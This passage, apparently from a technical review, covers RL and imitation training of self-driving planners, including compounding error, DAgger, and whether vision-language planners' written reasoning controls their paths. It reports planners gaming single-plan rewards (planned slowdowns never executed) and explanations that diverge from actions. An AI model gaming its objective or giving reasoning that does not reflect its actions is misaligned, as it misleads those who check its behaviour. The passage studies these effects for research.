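The wider reward lowered progress by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and all three planners avoided collisions slightly more often. But the new terms also reduce the weight of progress from 5/12 to 5/16, which might make a planner more cautious regardless of what the terms measure. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the trained planners ran fewer red lights or crossed fewer solid lines, so it's unclear whether the wider reward made them follow traffic rules more often.

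They also trained a planner for the closed-loop Bench2Drive:

| Training | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Efficiency | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.2 | 14.5 | 122.1 | 42.9 |
| RL with predicted PDMS | 51.4 | 20.8 | 124.0 | 19.2 |
| RL with rule-based PDMS | 55.0 | 25.0 | 124.4 | 14.8 |
| RL with the wider reward | 57.1 | 27.2 | 128.3 | 11.4 |

Here the wider reward didn't slow the car down, since efficiency, which measures speed relative to other traffic, rose slightly. But comfort fell each time the driving score rose, ending at about a quarter of its value before RL. Command following and legality don't address that loss. Fu and colleagues suggest adding extended comfort to the reward but haven't tested it.

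## Errors that grow as the planner acts on its own earlier plans

A planner that plans well from a human driver's position can still drive badly, because half a second later it has to plan from a position its own earlier plan led to. Suppose a car enters a left turn pointing two degrees too far to the right. Human drivers seldom do this, so the training data contains few examples of how to correct it. The next plan may turn too little, leaving the car pointing even further off, in a position that is even rarer in the data. After a few more plans the car is on the sidewalk, even though each plan was only slightly wrong.

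Researchers call this compounding error. It is the kind of distribution shift that comes from the planner's own driving.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the planner takes a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reached. Its expected extra cost compared with the expert is then at most

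T² × ε

The square comes from mistakes that the planner never recovers from. A mistake at the first step can spoil all T steps, a mistake at the second step can spoil T − 1, and so on. If the risk is the same at every step, the expected cost is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T × (T + 1) / 2

If the planner instead recovered after a single bad step, the expected number of bad steps would be only ε × T. The table compares the two cases for a planner that replans every half second and errs 0.1% of the time.

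| Length of drive | Steps | Expected bad steps, recovering at once | Expected bad steps, never recovering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 8 | 0.008 | 0.036 |
| 1 minute | 120 | 0.12 | 7.3 |
| 2 minutes | 240 | 0.24 | 28.9 |

Doubling the drive from one minute to two doubles the total error if it grows linearly with time, and quadruples it if it grows quadratically. Over four seconds, the total is tiny either way, so a short test can easily miss the difference.

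The result is an upper bound that counts each action as either right or wrong, although a path can be off by a few centimetres and do no harm. It also assumes nothing about how the planner behaves after a mistake, because ε covers only situations the expert encounters. A planner that steers back to its lane will do much better than this bound.

Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds in which the learner itself acts. The best-known method of this kind is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

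1. Train the planner on the expert's driving.
2. Let the planner drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the training data, retrain on all of it, and repeat.

The planner's error rate now refers to the situations it actually meets. If it errs in 0.1% of those, a two-minute drive contains 0.24 mistakes on average, and the expected total no longer grows with the square of the drive's length. However, one mistake can still do serious harm if it can't be undone, and the expert must be able to choose a good action from positions it would never have reached itself.

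### Planning from a displaced start

The second stage of NAVSIM-v2 tests recovery in a limited way by making the planner start from artificial views around the human driver's later position. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu et al.) compares planners before and after RL in both stages. The table gives their scores out of 100 for staying on the drivable area.

| Planner | Original start, before → after RL | Displaced start, before → after RL |
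|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 82.7 → 90.7 | 72.1 → 72.6 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 84.2 → 91.1 | 72.1 → 72.8 |
| Qwen-Drive | 88.7 → 94.0 | 75.3 → 78.2 |
| NoRD | 65.1 → 83.6 | 59.3 → 71.3 |

RL raised ReCogDrive-2B's score by 8 points when it began from the original starting positions, but by only half a point when it began from the displaced ones. The model had learned to stay on the road from places where a human had driven, and almost none of this carried over to places a few metres away. NoRD kept about two thirds of its gain from the displaced positions, so the loss isn't inevitable.

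All four planners score lower in the second stage, perhaps not only because of displacement but also because the images there are artificial. Image quality could also account for part of the lost gain, because RL makes planners depend more on the camera, so flaws in the images might hurt them more after RL than before.

This stage still falls short of repeated driving because the planner never continues from the exact position and speed that its own plan produced.

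### From NAVSIM scores to Bench2Drive scores

A single-plan test would still rank planners correctly if compounding error affected them all equally. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* by collecting published results for eight planners scored on both NAVSIM and the closed-loop Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDMS | Rank | Bench2Drive driving score | Rank |
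|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.0 | 2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.2 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.8 | 5 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.2 | 3 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.9 | 4 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.7 | 6 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 60.0 | 7 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.8 | 8 |

The squared differences in rank add up to 8, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 6 × 8 / (8 × 63), or 0.90. The older measure, distance from the human's path, had no significant correlation with the driving score in a set of seven planners. PDMS is therefore an improvement, and it separates weak planners from strong ones well.

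The formula is less useful for choosing among strong planners. For the top five, it gives a correlation of only 0.6, and all five change rank. Eight planners is also a small sample, and Wang and colleagues note that repeated runs of one planner on Bench2Drive can differ by about 5 points.

Of the parts of PDMS, progress predicted the driving score best (0.83) and collision avoidance predicted it worst (0.45), probably because seven of the eight planners had collision scores within about 1.5 points of each other. Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to its caution, which they say leads to penalties for slow driving. But most of their comparison uses a version of the Bench2Drive rules that reports slow driving separately instead of deducting it from the driving score, so caution can explain the drop only if it made SafeDrive run out of time or get blocked on some routes.

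They also suggest a "snowball effect", in which driving slightly too slowly lowers the progress score by about 2% over four seconds but makes the car miss a green light on a longer route. This is plausible, but a comparison of published averages can't test it.

### Ordinary turns

Gao and colleagues tested compounding error more directly with LaWanle, a benchmark of 269 ordinary turns from three photorealistic closed-loop simulators. A planner fails a turn if it leaves the road, causes a collision, misses the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Running a red light or crossing a lane marking doesn't count as a failure.

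| Turns passed (%) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| AutoVLA | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| DrivoR | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| garage | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

In closed-loop driving, the six planners passed 36% of the turns on average. Four of them were also scored on NAVSIM, where 86% to 95% of their plans for turns succeeded under a stricter rule. Other traffic explains little of the difference, since at-fault collisions with vehicles made up only about a tenth of the closed-loop failures.

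Some of the gap comes from the simulators. Planners did best on the simulator their developers had used, and on Odyssey a planner that leaves its route at one junction also fails the later turns on that route. But turns are also harder than ordinary driving. On Odyssey, DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage passed between a third and two fifths of the turns, compared with nearly nine tenths of equally long stretches of straight road.

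To find out where errors begin, Gao and colleagues ran each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting states, some half a metre to one side and others off by 3 degrees in heading or 1 m/s in speed. The planners mostly corrected these differences on the straight approach instead of letting them grow. The heading and speed errors were gone 10 metres before the junction.

The planner's heading errors grew inside the junction. Gao and colleagues compared pairs of runs in which the same planner passed a turn from one start and failed it from another. Before the junction, the failing run was about as likely as the passing one to be further from the human's heading. Five metres beyond the entry, the failing run was further off in 82% of the pairs.

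Turning the car by 4 degrees at the entry to a turn, towards the side where each planner was vulnerable, made garage fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed and WA-JEPA fail 14 of 44. Moving the car 5 centimetres sideways caused only one failure in 176 runs. Rotating each plan to cancel the car's heading error, typically by less than a degree, let garage pass 7 of 10 turns that it had failed in AlpaSim. The same rotations in random directions did not let it pass any.

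Both interventions covered small numbers of turns, but their results agree, and another measurement supports them. It shows that garage could plan a turn but often couldn't correct a small error during it. When garage planned from the human driver's positions inside a junction, its path strayed more than a metre from the human's within two seconds in only 2% to 3% of frames. When it planned from positions it had reached by itself, this rose to 12%.

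### Teaching a lane-keeping model to turn

DAgger should help with these errors, and Gao and colleagues tried it on the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They froze the model's image encoder and trained the remaining layers, which hold 5% of the parameters. After ordinary imitation learning, the model drove in the AlpaSim simulator, and a program labelled each position the model reached with a path back to the human driver's trajectory.

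| Turns passed (%) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lane-keeping model | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| After both training stages | 76 | 56 | 47 |

On AlpaSim, imitation learning alone had already raised the pass rate to 51%. Leaving out of the second stage the positions the model had reached itself, which are what distinguish DAgger, lowered the final pass rates by 9, 14 and 15 points on the three simulators. Including them therefore helped even on the two simulators where the model never trained, but it accounts for only part of the improvement. Collecting the closed-loop data took about 28 GPU-hours, and training took one.

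A less demanding method is to push the car off its line on purpose and train the planner to return. Codevilla and colleagues, among many others, have used such recovery data. In this case, the trained model recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a control trained equally long without the new data. But it passed no more ordinary turns than the control on any simulator, and on HUGSIM its pass rate was 17 percentage points lower.

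The retrained model seems to have learned another shortcut, which was to use the navigation route it received to find its way back. Odyssey's routes can be metres away from the lane at corners. On 12 Odyssey turns that the model had driven cleanly before this training, it now passed 2 with the usual route and 11 with an accurate one. Training on artificial errors may therefore teach a planner to correct those errors without helping it correct its own.

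### The same planner with two ways of moving the car

DAgger changes the situations in the training data, but most reinforcement learning for driving planners does not. This reinforcement learning scores four-second plans that start from recorded moments, and after this training some planners drive worse when they have to replan.

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu and colleagues ran planners for four seconds in 288 difficult scenes, replanning every half second. They moved the car in two ways. In one, a tracking controller and a bicycle model followed the plan, as in NAVSIM. In the other, which they call playback, the simulator placed the car exactly at the position planned for half a second later. The traffic, scoring, random seeds and each planner's first plan were the same in both. Scores are closed-loop PDMS out of 100.

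| Planner | Tracking controller, before → after | Playback, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| DrivoR, adding TOAD's search | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

For both ReCogDrive planners and Qwen-Drive, RL improved driving with the tracking controller but made it much worse with playback. After RL, the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road fell from 66 to 27 with the controller and rose from 26 to 111 with playback.

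This reversal depended on replanning. When Zhu and colleagues had Qwen-Drive carry out its entire first plan without replanning, switching from the controller to playback changed the RL version's score by only half a point.

Qwen-Drive's speeds show what went wrong. In an earlier set of playback runs, 82.6% of the RL version's 2,296 plans predicted that the car would slow down between half a second and one second ahead. But the car drove only the first half second, and the next plan then raised the speed for the moment when the car should have been slowing. The change in the car's speed from one plan to the next is

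planned change + revision by the next plan

Suppose a plan has the car travelling at 8.0 m/s after half a second and 7.5 m/s after one second. At the half-second mark, a new plan revises the one-second speed to 9.7 m/s, an increase of 2.2 m/s. The car then speeds up by 1.7 m/s over the next half second instead of slowing by 0.5 m/s as first planned.

The RL version's average speed revision was 2.2 m/s, compared with −0.3 m/s for the imitation-only version. All seven revisions raised the speed in 196 scenes, up from one scene before RL. Each plan could look reasonable because it included a slowdown that the car never reached.

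In the matched test, the tracking controller cut the average revision from 2.2 to 0.6 m/s. Zhu and colleagues think the controller may filter out the sudden changes that cause trouble under playback, but they haven't isolated which changes matter. A real car can't jump to a planned position, so the playback results don't predict how these planners would perform on a road. They show that the benefit of RL can depend on the controller.

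### A small speed error at every replan

The same kind of failure occurred when the simulated car moved more like a real one. In Released-to-Real, Zhu and colleagues also applied RL to SimWAM after fine-tuning it on the city drive. They rewarded each complete plan using their extended version of EPDMS, then tested the planner on the same 90 four-second events in a simulator that generates new camera images as the car moves.

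| Training | Open-loop score | Success (%) | Collisions (%) | Rule violations (%) | Speed offset (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 0.18 |
| Imitation learning | 0.784 | 84.4 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 0.64 |
| Imitation, then RL on whole plans | 0.809 | 78.1 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 0.70 |
| Imitation, then HA-RL | 0.785 | 95.2 | 1.9 | 0.0 | −0.07 |

Reinforcement learning on whole plans gave the best open-loop score but the worst driving. Collisions rose from 4.4% to 12.2%, though nearly half of that rise came with the imitation stage rather than with reinforcement learning.

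The last column shows how much the planned speed exceeds the car's current speed in the first part of the plan, the only part the car drives before replanning. Zhu and colleagues measured this by changing the speed input while keeping the images fixed. A single offset of 0.70 m/s hardly matters, but if it carried over in full through seven replans, the car would be going almost 5 m/s (18 km/h) too fast by the end of the event.

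Such an error barely changes the reward. When Zhu and colleagues made the first segment of the human's path 1 m/s faster in 300 training frames, the path's score changed by less than 0.001 on average. The reward therefore gave RL almost no signal to remove the offset that imitation learning had left.

Their remedy, Human-Anchored Reinforcement Learning (HA-RL), scores what happens when the planner keeps replanning. The car's speed and position follow the planner's own driving, while the camera images stay as recorded. The reward is

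driving score × (0.5 + 0.5 × human term)

The human term is 0 if the first segment is unsafe. Otherwise, it is 1 if the segment's speed change is within 1 m/s of the range seen in human driving, and falls to 0 over the next 1 m/s. If a rollout has a driving score of 0.9 but its first segment speeds up by 1.5 m/s more than any human did, the human term is 0.5 and the reward is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675.

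On its own, scoring the repeated driving raised the success rate from 78.1% to 94.4%, and the human term added less than one percentage point.

Because HA-RL keeps the recorded images, a rollout takes 0.9 seconds, compared with 17 seconds when a video model generates new ones. RL with generated images did no better (93.0%). But the recorded images no longer quite match the car's position. Using them is acceptable for a few seconds of driving near the human's path, but would probably fail on a long drive or a large detour.

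RL on whole plans improved the same planner when Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data. Collisions fell from 4.4% to 3.1%, and the success rate rose slightly, from 88.3% to 89.6%. HA-RL reached a success rate of 90.9%. The damage in the first experiment may therefore depend on the 13 kilometres of city driving used there, which left a large speed offset that RL preserved.

### Pedestrians behind parked vehicles

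Open-loop training can also backfire without RL. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach planners to handle a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. They rebuilt real nuScenes streets as 3D scenes and inserted the vehicle and the pedestrian. The correct paths came from a rule-based expert that slows before the hidden area and brakes when the pedestrian appears.

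They call the method a flywheel because it repeats. After each round of training, they measured how often the planner failed at each level of difficulty and generated more scenes where it failed most. Every scene had a twin without the pedestrian, to catch planners that brake at every parked vehicle. When they trained ReCogDrive without the twins, its plans avoided the pedestrian 94% of the time instead of 75%, but the car made only 22% of normal progress when nobody was there.

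After five rounds, AutoVLA's share of collision-free results in the open-loop test had more than doubled, from 26.1% to 57.9%. Then Luo and colleagues let the planners drive:

| Planner | Measure (%) | Before | After open-loop training | After closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Pedestrian collisions | 35.6 | 74.9 | 12.3 |
| AutoVLA | Safe passages | 59.5 | 22.7 | 78.5 |
| ReCogDrive | Pedestrian collisions | 43.6 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
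| ReCogDrive | Safe passages | 15.3 | 42.9 | 85.9 |

AutoVLA hit the pedestrian twice as often after open-loop training that had improved its plans. Two further rounds of closed-loop training brought the collision rate below its original level. ReCogDrive, however, improved at every stage, so developers can't tell from open-loop results whether open-loop training will make a planner drive better or worse when it acts on its own earlier plans.

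Both planners improved mainly by slowing down before they reached the parked vehicle. In the open-loop tests, once the pedestrian was visible, AutoVLA still braked harder in only 11.5% of cases and ReCogDrive in only 18.5%.

Luo and colleagues also tested ReCogDrive in a real car on a closed track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. The original version passed safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four, and the closed-loop version in two. Five trials are too few to rank the versions, but other measurements are consistent with these results. The closed-loop version was going 4.4 m/s when the dummy appeared, compared with 2.9 m/s for the open-loop version. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training had focused on the first point of each plan and neglected the rest. In simulation, the car followed only that first point, so training may have fitted the planner to how the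 simulated car moves rather than how the real car does.

Flywheel training also improved how often planners stopped at stop signs. The share of open-loop tests in which the planner stopped just before the line rose from 10.0% to 89.7% for AutoVLA and from 0% to 66.7% for ReCogDrive. When the same training started from versions already trained to handle pedestrians, the share reached only 59.9% for AutoVLA and 35.8% for ReCogDrive.

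*CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) found a similar split between planners. The researchers trained two planners on 100 generated near-collisions, each with a safe path to copy. In closed-loop tests with vehicles on a collision course, SparseDrive's collision rate fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. UniAD improved only slightly in these tests, despite large gains in open-loop tests. SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after two passes through the data and got worse with further training.

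### Reinforcement learning in a running simulator

The direct way to reduce compounding error is to let the planner drive during reinforcement learning and reward it for the whole drive. Yang and colleagues define post-training by its aim of improving closed-loop behaviour instead of fitting recordings more closely. Most developers have avoided training this way because it requires new camera images for every position the car reaches.

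In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026) first trained a vision-language planner by imitation. They then froze its vision and language networks and used reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator to train a small network that corrects the planned path and speed. The reward is based on the distance completed along the route, and a collision, red-light violation or stop-sign violation ends the drive with a penalty.

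On 36 routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, reinforcement learning raised the imitation-trained planner's driving score from 18.4 to 39.9 and its success rate from zero to a quarter of routes. A large gain makes sense here because compounding error should do the most damage on long routes.

On Bench2Drive's much shorter routes, CLEAR's driving score was 86.8, against 85.1 for SimLingo, the imitation-trained planner it builds on. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs. CLEAR did better at giving way (70.0% against 53.3%) but worse in the traffic-sign scenarios (69.8% against 82.5%), even though its reward penalises running red lights and stop signs. A version of CLEAR with SimLingo's language model scored 67.9% on signs, so the newer language model doesn't explain the lower score.

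Training took about six days and used 100 million samples from 64 copies of CARLA. The copies ran on 32 older graphics processors, and the planner ran on eight high-end H100 AI chips.

A planner trained on CARLA's computer-drawn streets may not transfer to a real car. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from real recordings. It finds scenes where an imitation-trained planner would crash or leave the road, and rebuilds each as a 3D scene that can be rendered from any position. A second model generates new behaviour for the other road users, such as a car suddenly cutting in, so one recording can yield hundreds of variations. The planner then trains by reinforcement learning on the moments where it fails or nearly fails. To preserve its ordinary driving, the training mixes in normal recordings and penalises large departures from the planner's earlier behaviour.

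On rare, dangerous scenes from nuPlan, this helped much more than doubling the imitation data. *World Engine* also reports a test on a production-scale planner trained on over 80,000 hours of driving. RL cut the planner's collision rate by up to 45.5% across more than 10,000 simulated scenarios. This is stronger evidence than a gain on a weak research planner, because the planner was already good before RL and the test was closed-loop.

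The planner then drove 200 kilometres on real roads without the safety driver having to take over. This is encouraging but weak evidence about rare failures. If takeovers occur at random, a planner that needs one every 67 kilometres on average would have about a 5% chance of completing 200 kilometres without any.

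## When the written reasoning and the planned path disagree

Some vision-language planners write a short explanation before they plan a path. Suppose a car using one of these planners approaches a junction at 10 m/s. The planner writes that the light is red and the car should stop, but its path continues through the junction at the same speed. Someone reading only the explanation would think the planner had interpreted the scene correctly, but a car following the path would run the light.

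NoRD shows that a planner can plan well without written reasoning. Developers add it partly to improve driving in difficult scenes and partly to let people check why the car acts as it does. People can't use the text for that check if it doesn't affect the path.

### How a planner produces text and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a planner that treats the camera images, the car's recent motion, the reasoning and the path as one sequence. A language model processes the images and motion and writes about 40 tokens of reasoning. A second network then generates a six-second path from the language model's internal representations of the images, motion and reasoning. Writing the reasoning takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed for each plan.

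During imitation learning, the language model learns to predict both the reference explanation and the expert's path. Training minimises the sum

−log P(text | inputs) − log P(path | text, inputs)

The first term is small if the planner predicts the explanation well, and the second is small if it predicts the path well. Neither term measures whether the explanation and path agree. They nearly always agree in the training data, so a planner that predicts both well is also consistent there. But the second term lets the planner predict the path from the text, the other inputs, or both. If speed and past positions already predict the path well, training does little to make the planner use the text. At the red light, it could get the explanation from the image and the path from the car's steady speed.

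The link between text and path is even weaker in some designs. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some planners produce the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. The explanation may then be a rationalisation of a decision made some other way.

### Knowing a rule, recognising that it applies, and acting on it

To stop at a red light, a planner has to know that red means stop, recognise that this light is red and governs its lane, and plan a path that stops. In the example, the written reasoning suggests that the planner can do the first two, but the path it plans does not stop.

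Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested the first two abilities in *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*. They used GPT-4o to write about 26,000 multiple-choice questions from the official driver's handbooks of all US states and Washington, DC, and had people check them. GPT-4o correctly answered 97.3% of the questions on right of way and lane choice when it was given relevant handbook passages and reasoned step by step.

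GPT-4o did much worse when it had to judge right of way from a picture of a junction. Its accuracy was between 50.5% and 60.4%, depending on the type of junction and the camera angle, while guessing would give about 25%. It got about 94% of the picture questions on signs right, so its main difficulty was probably working out who goes first from the vehicles' positions. Newer models may do better. Fine-tuning improved a model with only 2 billion parameters from near chance to between 74% and 87% on the junction pictures.

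These questions don't test driving. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning two models on the questions moved their planned paths on nuScenes closer to the human driver's by an average of 0.07 and 0.35 metres. But they note that nuScenes has few signs, so the smaller distance doesn't show that the models followed more rules.

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) compared how well fifteen vision-language models understand driving with how well they drive in closed loop. The models answered questions about driving scenes and then controlled a simulated car in 100 scenarios. The table gives the rank correlation between their scores on each kind of question and their driving scores.

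| Kind of question | Correlation with driving score |
|---|---|
| Recognising objects, hazards and distances | 0.66 |
| Combining camera views, moments and positions | 0.60 |
| Predicting actions and ordering events | 0.42 |

Models that understood scenes better tended to drive better, but with 15 models, the correlation of 0.42 could be due to chance. The correlation was weakest for the questions closest to written reasoning.

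All the models drove badly. The best scored 12.6, apparently out of 100, and the median was 1.1. Most were general models with no driving training that had to output control commands directly, so these scores are weak evidence about trained planners. But fine-tuning one model on the questions it was weakest at, without any driving practice, raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0, so better understanding can improve driving, at least from a very low level.

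Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether driving models could answer questions about a hypothetical change to a scene, such as a green light being red instead, and plan a path for the changed scene. Across models, answer accuracy did not correlate significantly with path accuracy. Many models overreacted or kept their original path. But the change appeared only in the question, while the images still showed the original scene, so a planner that relied on its cameras over the text would also fail this test.

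### Replacing the reasoning and the inputs

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case against written reasoning in *More Than Meets the Eye?* They built a dataset of about 50,000 nuPlan samples with explanations by GPT-4.1, which received the true positions of nearby objects and the human driver's future path. They then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, leaving out different kinds of information. In the table, "text inputs" means the ego state, past positions and navigation goal given to the planner as text. The results are for three-second plans.

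| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15 |
| Without reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45 |
| With reasoning, without past positions | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.09 |
| With reasoning, without any text inputs | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58 |

Removing the reasoning hardly changed the scores, and neither did removing both the reasoning and the camera images. Removing the text inputs tripled the collision rate, even though the planner still had its images and reasoning. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because the text inputs include the car's speed.

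While a trained planner was planning, Song and colleagues also replaced the driving decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene. Its closed-loop score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. When they instead replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, the score fell to 92.3.

Changing the text inputs had a much larger effect. In one test, they added a false sideways speed to the ego state and compared how far the end of the path moved with how far that speed alone would carry the car:

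relative effect = movement of the endpoint / (false share of speed × speed × time)

For a car travelling at 10 m/s, a false sideways speed of 10% is 1 m/s, which would move the car 3 metres in three seconds. The average relative effect at 10% was 2.17, so the planner reacted more than twice as strongly as expected from this calculation. The endpoints moved by 5.9 metres on average. GPT-4o, tested without driving training, had a relative effect of 1.35.

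In another test, they mirrored the car's past path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planner then reversed the direction of its planned path, but its written reasoning still supported the original direction. This happened in every sample they inspected, though they don't report how many that was. This result is the closest match to the red-light example, since the text fits the scene but the path doesn't.

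They also measured attention, the weight the network gives to earlier parts of the sequence. While the network produced the path, its final layer gave 27% of its attention to the text inputs, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. Attention is only indirect evidence of what determines an output, and the 19% given to the reasoning is substantial.

These results led to the "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", the idea that the reasoning is a by-product of training and doesn't cause the plan. Reinforcement learning with GRPO didn't change this, and the planner's closed-loop score afterward was 91.7, slightly lower than before. However, the reward covered only position, speed and output format, so it didn't directly encourage agreement between the text and the path.

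There is strong evidence that these planners relied on the text inputs. The evidence on whether reasoning can help is weaker, because a planner without cameras scored as well as any other. Apparently, three seconds of nuPlan driving rarely requires seeing the road, so this test would probably miss a benefit from reasoning that appears only in difficult scenes.

### How far the result generalises

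The trained models in the study were Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6, both with 7 billion parameters, and OmniDrive, an earlier driving model. All three gave similar results, but OmniDrive's results add little support because changing its text couldn't change its path. Its planning network doesn't use the written reasoning, as Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

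Manalu and colleagues tested four published planners without retraining them. They edited each planner's reasoning, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the path moved. To allow for sensitivity to wording, they subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison. The table gives the average movement along the path in metres.

| Planner | Reasoning deleted | Stated decision changed | Cameras blanked |
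|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was removed than when its meaning changed. Alpamayo-1.5 did respond to changes in meaning, but only about a fifth as much as to losing its cameras. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) cites a separate CARLA test in which Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning affected its actions and ORION's didn't. The by-product hypothesis therefore fits some planners much better than others.

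A planner is sometimes right to respond only weakly to altered reasoning text. If someone changes "stop" to "continue" while the cameras still show a red light, the safe response is to ignore the text.

Text and path can also agree without one controlling the other. AutoVLA's path went in the direction its text stated in 187 of 202 scenes where the text mentioned left or right, even though changing the text barely moved the path. Both may follow the navigation instruction. Alpamayo-1.5's path matched its stated direction in only 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance.

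That comparison may overstate the disagreement between Alpamayo-1.5's text and its path. The text often describes a slight nudge around an obstacle, while the test checks only which side the path ends on. A car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up on the left. But in some scenes, the text clearly changed but the path didn't. When the researchers erased the object a planner had cited, the planner's new text no longer mentioned it, but its path didn't always match the new text.

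### Rewarding agreement

*Alpamayo-R1* gives some evidence that written reasoning helps in difficult driving. In 75 hard closed-loop scenarios, the planner left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for a version trained on the same videos without reasoning. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which is within the margin of error. The benefit may come from learning to explain the scene during training, rather than from the text controlling each plan. This would fit the finding that Alpamayo-1.5's path hardly changed when its text was missing.

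Nvidia also found that a planner trained only by imitation still sometimes planned paths that contradicted its written reasoning. In one case, the reasoning was to stop at a stop sign and then move off, which was correct, but the planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. *WorkDrive* (2026), which trains a planner for roadworks, likewise adds a reward for matching the path to the reasoning, because fine-tuning on both can't ensure that they match.

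A program calculates Nvidia's agreement reward by classifying the path's steering and speed changes and comparing them with the action described in the text. The reward is 1 if both steering and speed match and 0 otherwise. Nvidia tested this reward on a small version of the planner, alongside rewards for good explanations and safe paths.

| Training | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters (%) | Distance from human's path (m) |
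|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.62 | 6.9 | 2.12 |
| RL for good explanations | 0.53 | 5.8 | 2.19 |
| Explanations and agreement | 0.85 | 6.2 | 1.92 |
| Explanations, agreement and safety | 0.83 | 3.7 | 1.94 |

Rewarding only the explanations improved them but reduced their agreement with the planned path. Adding a reward for agreement raised it from 0.53 to 0.85 and brought the path closer to the human driver's, but close encounters rose slightly. Close encounters fell clearly only when Nvidia also rewarded safety, although agreement didn't improve further.

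*Senna-2* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that proposed the by-product hypothesis, describes a system in which a language model chooses a speed action and a direction, such as "decelerate" and "go straight". A separate diffusion planner receives this decision and draws the path. The decision clearly affects the path, since forcing it to "accelerate" or "decelerate" on an empty road changed the car's speed accordingly. Giving the planner only the two chosen categories, without the language model's other features, cut at-fault collisions in closed-loop tests from 28.8% to 14.8%.

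The full system was then trained in three stages. The first taught general driving. The second used only samples where the decision and the path disagreed, with the human's path and the matching decision as the correct answers. The third used reinforcement learning in a closed-loop simulator, penalising small time margins and needlessly slow driving. The table reports agreement as an F1 score.

| Training so far | Agreement | Open-loop collisions (%) | Closed-loop at-fault collisions (%) |
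|---|---|---|---|
| General driving | 0.701 | 0.281 | 14.4 |
| With training for agreement | 0.764 | 0.290 | 11.8 |
| With closed-loop RL | 0.760 | 0.288 | 7.7 |

Training for agreement coincided with a small drop in closed-loop collisions, about 7 of the 256 test clips. RL then prevented about 10 more without raising agreement. The original Senna had an at-fault collision rate of 11.1% with an agreement of only 0.637, so greater agreement doesn't reliably mean fewer collisions. Song, Chen and colleagues credit their alignment method because Senna-2 also beat RAD, another planner trained with closed-loop RL, but their breakdown suggests that RL contributed more than the agreement stage.

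Neither study reports whether agreement reduced traffic violations. Senna-2 scores 99.8 for traffic lights on navtest, but DiffusionDrive gets the same score without a language model.

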